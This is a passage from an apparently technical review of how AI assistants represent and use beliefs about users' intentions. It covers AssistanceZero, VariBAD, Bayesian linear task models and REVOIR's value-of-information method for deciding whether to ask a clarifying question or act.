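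The network can learn to make this jump because it recomputes every probability after each action. But it doesn't get the new probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to the old ones, and no term in the loss enforces the martingale property. When that property fails, the search may overestimate or underestimate the information an action would reveal.

### Does the policy use the stated posterior?

Switching off the search in the test did not reduce AssistanceZero's performance. The policy head takes its input from the shared body of the network and does not receive the output of the reward-parameter head. With the search off, overwriting the posterior probabilities from the reward-parameter head would therefore not change what the assistant does.

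The policy may still depend on a belief, because it learned from searches that used the stated posterior, and both heads take the same activations as input. But it may instead have learned simple rules that imitate the search's choices, such as continuing any row the person has started. The comparison is also weak evidence about larger searches, because the search in the test ran only 20 simulations per move, compared with 100 in training.

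A causal intervention could help settle the question. Researchers would take histories in which the reward-parameter head assigns a probability of 0.4 to stone at some location, then edit the shared activations until that probability is 0.6 and the head's other probabilities barely change. If the policy uses this probability, it should now prefer placing stone to waiting. Edits of the same size that don't change the head's probabilities should have little effect. Even a positive result would leave some doubt, because the edit might also change a cue that the policy uses directly.

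Varying the penalty for a wrong block would be a stronger test. If the penalty is c instead of 1, placing stone is worthwhile only when p is above c/(1 + c), ignoring anything the assistant might learn by waiting. The threshold is 0.5 when c is 1 and 0.75 when c is 3. Researchers could train the assistant on several penalties, with the current one included in its input, and then test it on penalties not used in training. If the policy head switched from waiting to building when the network's output p was near the right threshold each time, and the edits moved its choices across that threshold, the results would be hard to explain unless the policy weighs a belief against the penalty.

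### Learning to help without a stated posterior

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained assistants that never output a belief about the reward. In their experiments, an assistant and a principal, which stands in for a human user during training, collect objects in a small grid. Only the principal is told which of two kinds of object to collect. Both agents are networks with memory that learn together from a shared reward.

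In one version, the pair loses 0.4 each time the principal moves, which gives the principal a reason to let the assistant do the work. The principal scored 1.2 alone. With an assistant, the pair scored 2.0 if the assistant had no memory, 3.6 if it had memory and 4.0 if it knew the target from the start. The assistant with memory therefore provided most of the benefit of one that knew the target. In a later experiment, people also scored significantly higher with a trained assistant than alone.

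With only two goals, however, an assistant can do well by following the rule "collect whatever the principal collects first". An ideal Bayesian assistant would often do the same, so the scores don't show whether the network represents a posterior. PPO's failure in the building game suggests that the success doesn't carry over easily to large problems, although the two studies used different learning methods.

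Training both agents together also lets them develop private conventions. *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) describes a helper that learned to interpret its partner's stillness. If the first object to appear was of the wrong kind, the partner did not move, and the helper inferred that the other kind was right. With the helper, the partner needed 3.98 actions per game instead of 29.48. The helper's inference is correct for that partner, but a person who stood still because she was distracted would mislead it. Woodward and colleagues tried to keep their agents' behaviour understandable to people by letting them communicate only through physical actions.

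### Passing a belief to the policy

A more direct way to connect belief and action is to make the belief an input to the policy. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) does this for agents that face an unknown task and have no human to assist. Like the safe agent that Li, Tang and Azizan trained, these agents use an encoder to turn the history into a bell-shaped distribution over a latent variable, m. But their policy receives the distribution's mean and spread instead of a single sampled value, so it can take the uncertainty into account. Its only other input is the physical state.

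The encoder learns with the help of a decoder, which predicts past and future states and rewards from m. Training maximises

E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | h) ‖ q_prev(m))

where τ is the whole episode, q is the current belief, q_prev is the belief one step earlier, and E averages over values of m drawn from q. The first term rewards good predictions, and the second penalises changes in the belief. The reward for good actions usually trains only the policy. Soufi Enayati and colleagues argue for this separation because policy updates are noisy and could tie the belief to whatever the current policy finds useful.

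In a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal, the agent searched cells systematically until it found the goal. The decoder gave visited cells no chance of a reward, and the spread of the belief fell to almost zero once the agent had found the goal. From the third attempt onwards, the agent performed as well as one that knew where the goal was. The exact Bayesian agent reached that level on its second attempt, while an agent that repeatedly picked one possible goal at random and went straight there needed six attempts.

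Still, the agent's belief about m may differ from its belief about the task. Suppose m stood for hypothesis A or B in the disk-tidying example, the decoder used the correct likelihoods, and the current belief in A was 0.8. If the decoder must predict ten more files, raising the belief in A to 0.997 maximises the training objective, even though no new evidence has arrived. This happens because the objective favours values of m that predict future files well on average, and A does this better than B. The decoder can avoid this overconfidence by learning values of m that stand for states of knowledge, such as "probably A". The agent may then be certain about m while remaining unsure about the user, so the spread of its belief about m does not reliably measure its uncertainty about the user.

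### Posterior collapse and the amortisation gap

Methods like VariBAD use variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the best available approximation from a simpler family. One way this can fail is posterior collapse, in which the belief stays at the prior whatever the agent observes. Early in training, m contains mostly noise, so the decoder may learn to predict without it. Changing the belief then adds a penalty to the loss without improving the predictions, so the encoder learns not to change it.

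An assistant whose posterior had collapsed could look cautious. In the disk example, P(A) would remain at 0.8 even after the user had discarded ten related files, so the assistant would still ask about the folder every time.

Exact methods fit a posterior to each history separately, but an encoder has to handle all histories with one set of weights. In variational inference, the amortisation gap is the accuracy lost when the encoder doesn't output the best approximation that the variational family allows. This definition is narrower than the one Genewein and colleagues use, which covers a network's whole departure from the exact Bayesian predictor.

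Suppose the disk assistant sees one discarded file and one kept file. The correct P(A) is 0.63, but the encoder outputs 0.96. The assistant then deletes the folder, which has an expected reward of −1.05, instead of asking, which has an expected reward of 5.32. The encoder can make mistakes like this even when its average error across histories is low, and they matter most near the threshold between asking and acting.

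### Exact updates in a linear model

You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, avoid both problems by restricting how rewards depend on the task. A neural network turns each situation into a list of features φ, and the reward is a weighted sum, φ·w, plus noise. The weights w differ between tasks and have a Gaussian prior. If the noise has a known variance of 1, the exact posterior is also Gaussian, with

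Λ′ = Λ + Σ φφᵀ and μ′ = Λ′⁻¹(Λμ + Σ φr)

where μ is the mean, Λ is the precision (the inverse of the covariance), r is an observed reward, and the sums run over observations. The full method also infers the noise and models how the world responds to actions. Because the updates only add up terms, the order of the evidence makes no difference. The probability of the data has an exact formula as well, so the feature network can be trained on it directly, without a separate encoder.

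The inference is exact, but the policy receives only the posterior means. You and Kurniawati report that giving it the covariances made training very unstable. Suppose a single feature always equals 1, and its weight w has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1. One reward of 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. Three rewards that average 2/3 give the same mean but a variance of 0.25.

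For an immediate choice between earning w and earning 0, the agent needs only the mean. But learning w exactly before choosing would be worth about 0.10 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. If learning w meant giving up 0.07 in reward, the agent should do it only in the first case. A policy given the same mean in both cases can't make this distinction. The best-performing version also rescaled the means to a nearly fixed length, which removes another clue to how much evidence the agent has.

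On simulated robots, the method had the highest overall success rate of those tested on two sets of manipulation tasks, including tasks absent from training. In running tasks, it matched or beat several methods that had trained for ten times as many steps. Part of that advantage may come from its learning algorithm, which is more sample-efficient than those most of the other methods used. None of the tasks required a robot to infer a person's wishes or decide whether to ask.

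Overwriting the belief just before the agent acts makes the differences between these designs clearer. The table shows what effect this would have in each design, given how it connects belief to action.

| Design | What someone overwrites | Effect on the next action |
|---|---|---|
| AssistanceZero, search on | Stated probabilities for the plan | Search uses different expected rewards |
| AssistanceZero, search off | Stated probabilities for the plan | None |
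| VariBAD | Mean and spread of m | Policy gets a different input |
| Bayesian linear model | Posterior mean | Policy gets a different input |
| Bayesian linear model | Posterior covariance | None |

Even when the new belief reaches the policy, the policy may be unable to use it. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that on tasks outside the training distribution, the encoder's inference is likely to be wrong and the policy is likely to be unable to interpret the changed posterior. A correct belief would fix only the first problem. They suggest monitoring the decoder's prediction errors to detect unfamiliar tasks, and then training the encoder, the decoder and possibly the policy further, or planning explicitly.

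## Can an explicit Bayesian calculation be wrapped around a language model?

AssistanceZero can output a posterior because every house fits the same grid, but nobody can list in advance everything a user might mean by a request in ordinary language. A designer can instead leave the inference to an ordinary program and have a language model supply its inputs: some candidate intents, the likelihood of what the user said under each one, and the value of each possible action. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a similar program, but they decoded its input beliefs from a model's activations rather than having the model write them out.

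### Flights, products and charging stations

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, computed a posterior over flight preferences from what people typed. Each user had a hidden weight for each of eight flight features and described the flight she wanted from a set of three. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" reveals which flight suits her best, but her wording also suggests that she cares about the airline. The likelihood therefore mixes two models:

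P(u | θ) = α · P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

Here u is the message, P_action is high if u picks out the best available flight under θ, and P_reward is high if u describes θ itself. Trained networks supplied both terms. With α at 0.5, the program chose the right flight in 59.1 per cent of new sets, compared with 52.8 per cent using only P_action and 57.8 per cent using only P_reward.

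Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, used a posterior to choose questions, without task-specific training. The user wants one of ten products. GPT-4 proposes eight yes-or-no questions and judges which answers would be consistent with each product. The program then asks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty (the lowest expected entropy). If all ten products are equally likely, a question that splits them five and five removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while one that separates a single product from the rest removes 0.47 bits on average. In 150 shopping tasks with simulated users, this method did better after three questions than GPT-4's unaided questions did after four.

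*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to general decisions, such as where to build a charging station. A language model lists relevant factors and roughly rates 128 combinations of them on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The program turns these ratings into numbers and fits a Bayesian network, a model of how the factors jointly affect the outcome. Because it treats the factors as independent, two factors that each imply a probability of 0.75 combine to give 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.9. This is too high if the factors are "busy road" and "heavy traffic", which are largely the same evidence.

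### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes REVOIR, a system from September 2026 that plays a conversational assistance game. The state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far, and θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. The user makes a request, and the assistant either asks a question or takes an action, which can be just an answer. The user and the assistant both receive the value of the outcome under θ minus a penalty for communicating. In one version the assistant's action ends the game, and in the other the user can correct the assistant and let it try again.

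With a fixed model of the user, this is an assistance POMDP. REVOIR solves it approximately by looking one step ahead. In the question-answering test, each turn works as follows:

1. The language model lists five intents that fit the conversation. It may keep or drop intents from the previous turn.
2. The model rates from 0 to 10 how consistent each intent is with the conversation, and the program turns the ratings into weights wᵢ that add up to 1.
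3. The model drafts an answer a and rates its value G(a, θᵢ) under each intent. Acting is worth Σ wᵢ · G(a, θᵢ), minus the cost of reading the answer.
4. The model writes five possible questions and imagines how a user with each intent would reply. After each imagined reply, the system updates the weights and values a new answer. The average of these values, minus the cost of the question and reply, is the value of asking.
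5. The program asks the best question if that is worth more than acting.

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and REVOIR assigns a weight of 0.6 to the 1947 film and 0.4 to the 1994 remake. If naming the actor from the right film is worth 1 and naming the other is worth 0, answering immediately has an expected value of 0.6. Asking which film the user means is worth 0.9 if the exchange subtracts 0.1. But if the user can correct a wrong answer, and the correction also subtracts 0.1, the expected value of answering immediately rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.96. Answering immediately is then better than asking, because the 0.1 is subtracted only 40% of the time instead of every time.

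To save computation, REVOIR sets the probability of a correction to one minus the largest weight, regardless of the answer. An answer that named both actors would be right under either intent, but REVOIR would still assign a 40% chance of correction and value the answer at 1.36, even though no outcome is worth more than 1. This shortcut can make REVOIR act when it should ask a question.

### Results and costs

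The first test uses ambiguous factual questions. Another language model plays the user, and a grader, also a language model, scores the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when its answer ended the conversation. ReAct is a standard prompting method in which the model reasons in words before each action. REVOIR's word budgets set how long messages can be before they are penalized.

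| Method | Questions asked | Answer score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | – |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.28 | 0.451 | – |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.86 | 0.522 | – |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 2,600 |
| ReAct, vote among 20 samples | 5.63 | 0.564 | 73,900 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 10,600 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 21,500 |

With this small model, REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. With the smallest budget, it scored about the same as ReAct while asking half as many questions but using four times as many tokens. REVOIR's lead was clearer with GPT-5.4-mini, where it outscored every version of ReAct when the answer was final. Giving ReAct more reasoning effort did not reliably help, and above a low level of effort the model asked very few questions.

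REVOIR also asked fewer questions at all seven budgets when users could correct its mistakes. The total number of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven budgets, while it rose for every other interactive method. This is evidence that the calculation affects behaviour, since a fixed habit of asking would not change because users could correct mistakes later.

However, the grader did not penalise long answers that covered several interpretations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat all the interactive methods by giving such answers when it responded directly with more than minimal reasoning. Human checks of the simulated user are only moderately reassuring. People agreed with it about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but they were satisfied in 74, so a simulator that accepted every answer would have agreed with them slightly more often.

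In the second test, an assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR represents the preferences either as six complete profiles or as 16 separate preferences, each with its own probability. The table gives results for users who were not in the fine-tuned model's training data. The examples in two of the rows are other users' preference profiles.

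| Method | Questions asked | Preferences satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 28.6 |
| ReAct | 2.4 | 36.8 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 9.5 | 42.9 |
| Always ask | 22.4 | 50.8 |
| REVOIR, complete profiles | 2.0 | 33.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 2.2 | 49.5 |
| REVOIR, complete profiles, with examples | 2.4 | 50.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 2.0 | 56.0 |
| Told the preferences | 0 | 65.5 |

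The best version satisfied 13 percentage points more of the preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions. But the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the user and the assistant, so REVOIR's forecasts of the user's replies were probably more accurate than they would be for a human user.

A method that needs no training is easier to move to a new task. The fine-tuning method needed newly prepared examples for the question-answering test, and the resulting model did worse than answering directly. Still, REVOIR needed new parts for the kitchen: a planner, a simulator of the plan's effects, a judge, and a rule that all questions come before any action. The calculation also requires many model calls. Each turn, the program evaluates three questions with four imagined users. If it rescores all 16 preferences separately after every imagined reply, one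 turn takes about 240 calls. AssistanceZero requires extensive training for a single game, but its policy can then choose each action in one pass.

Neither REVOIR test varies the harm from a wrong action. The formal game can include this harm, but the question-answering program penalizes only words and the kitchen program penalizes only questions. The results therefore show that REVOIR adapts to the penalty for communicating, but not that it becomes more careful when a mistake could be disastrous.

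### Errors move into the inputs

Wrapping a calculation around the model solves one problem with trained policies. A developer can read REVOIR's list of intents, change an intent's weight and recalculate whether to ask. The stated belief controls that decision because the program has no other way to make it. The belief has less control over REVOIR's answers to factual questions, because the model that writes them receives the conversation as well as the intent weights. If someone overwrote those weights, the model could still base its answer on the conversation. In the kitchen, by contrast, the model plans from the stated preferences without receiving the earlier questions and replies.

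But a trained network still supplies the hypotheses, likelihoods and utilities, so its errors enter the calculation. The kitchen results show how much these inputs can affect performance. Without examples, REVOIR did no better than ReAct when its hypotheses were complete profiles, but beat ReAct by about 13 points when they were separate preferences. It used the same rule for choosing between asking and acting in both cases.

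Lin and colleagues measured the effect of errors in the likelihood more directly. Their network for matching messages to flights picked the right flight 74 per cent of the time. After six messages, the full program led the version using only P_reward by about 2 points, and by 6 when they skipped the updates for which the network picked the wrong flight. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use likelihoods of 0 or 1, so a single misjudged answer can permanently eliminate the product the user wants.

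An intent that the model never proposes has zero probability, like a kind of user missing from the training distribution. REVOIR can add intents after each message, which an exact Bayesian agent with a fixed prior cannot do. But when it calculates the value of a question, it simulates replies only from the intents already on its list. In the disk-tidying example, the list might contain five reasons for wanting the folder gone and omit the possibility that the user still needs it. Every simulated reply would then lead to the same deletion, so the question would appear to have no value, and the assistant would delete the folder without asking.

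### Are the supplied probabilities calibrated?

If REVOIR's weights were calibrated, intents with a weight of 0.7 would be correct about 70 per cent of the time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* reports no test of this. Researchers could run one on the ambiguous questions, because the dataset records what each user meant. They could check how often the true intent appears on the list and what weight it receives.

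The conversion from ratings to weights is one reason to want such a test. Suppose one intent is rated 10 (strongly consistent) and another 5 (neutral). Dividing each rating by the total gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The kitchen program with complete profiles uses a softmax, which exponentiates the ratings before dividing, and a standard softmax would give 0.993 and 0.007. The disk assistant would ask at 0.67 and delete at 0.993, so the choice of formula could determine whether it deletes the folder. REVOIR does not use the model's own probabilities for the text because typos and text length often affect them.

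The question-answering program rates the whole conversation again each turn instead of multiplying its previous belief by a new likelihood. If a second reply supports the leading intent as strongly as the first did, the ratings may stay at 10 and 5, which gives that intent a probability of 0.67. Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise it to 0.8. One version of the kitchen program instead adds up the evidence, as Bayes' rule requires when probabilities are written as logarithms. With separate preferences, this version satisfied 56.0 per cent with examples and 49.5 per cent without, compared with 55.8 and 51.0 per cent for the version that rated everything again. The two methods therefore performed similarly in this test, perhaps because the assistant asked only two or so questions.

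REVOIR's results held up when the simulated user sometimes gave dismissive replies that REVOIR's internal user model did not anticipate, such as "Just go with your best guess". This is encouraging, but such replies contain little evidence for any intent, so a user who gave misleading answers would be a harder test of the likelihood.

Feng and colleagues tested BIRD's probabilities only against people's rankings. For 350 pairs of conditions, people judged which one better supported an outcome or whether both supported it equally. BIRD's F1 score was 0.59, while GPT-4 scored 0.29 when it estimated each probability separately and 0.54 when it compared the two conditions directly. Because the test checked only the order of the probabilities, a program that gave 0.6 and 0.7 would be marked correct even if the correct values were 0.9 and 0.95. The test also left out cases where BIRD returned "unknown"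 because none of its factors applied. When used to make decisions, BIRD beat step-by-step reasoning by less than two points on each of three benchmarks with Llama 3.1, and did worse on two of them with Llama 2.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a test of coherence. The test takes a model's priors, likelihoods and posteriors from separate runs, and measures how well the model's actual updates correlate with those implied by its priors and likelihoods. A model could score perfectly even if its likelihoods were incorrect or every update were twice as large as it should be.

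### When the model writes the program

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) question whether language models still need such wrappers. They found that models generally break Bayes' rule when updating beliefs without reasoning. But modern reasoning models computed posteriors exactly in a fictional world of proteins and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When these models could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

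These results suggest that the calculation is becoming easier than specifying its inputs. In the protein world, the researchers choose the probability distributions that link each class of protein to the measurements, so there is a correct posterior. Nobody has the corresponding distribution for what a user would say if she still needed a folder. A model that writes its own Bayesian program must still make up that likelihood and select which intents to include. In the researchers' other test, a game of 20 Questions about animals, the model likewise keeps a limited list, and any animal not on it has zero probability.

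A wrapper also runs the calculation on every turn, whereas a model that can do it may not do so unprompted. In the ReAct results, for example, extra reasoning did not lead the models to ask more questions. The REVOIR paper suggests that the models spent that reasoning on composing a better answer instead of considering whether to ask.
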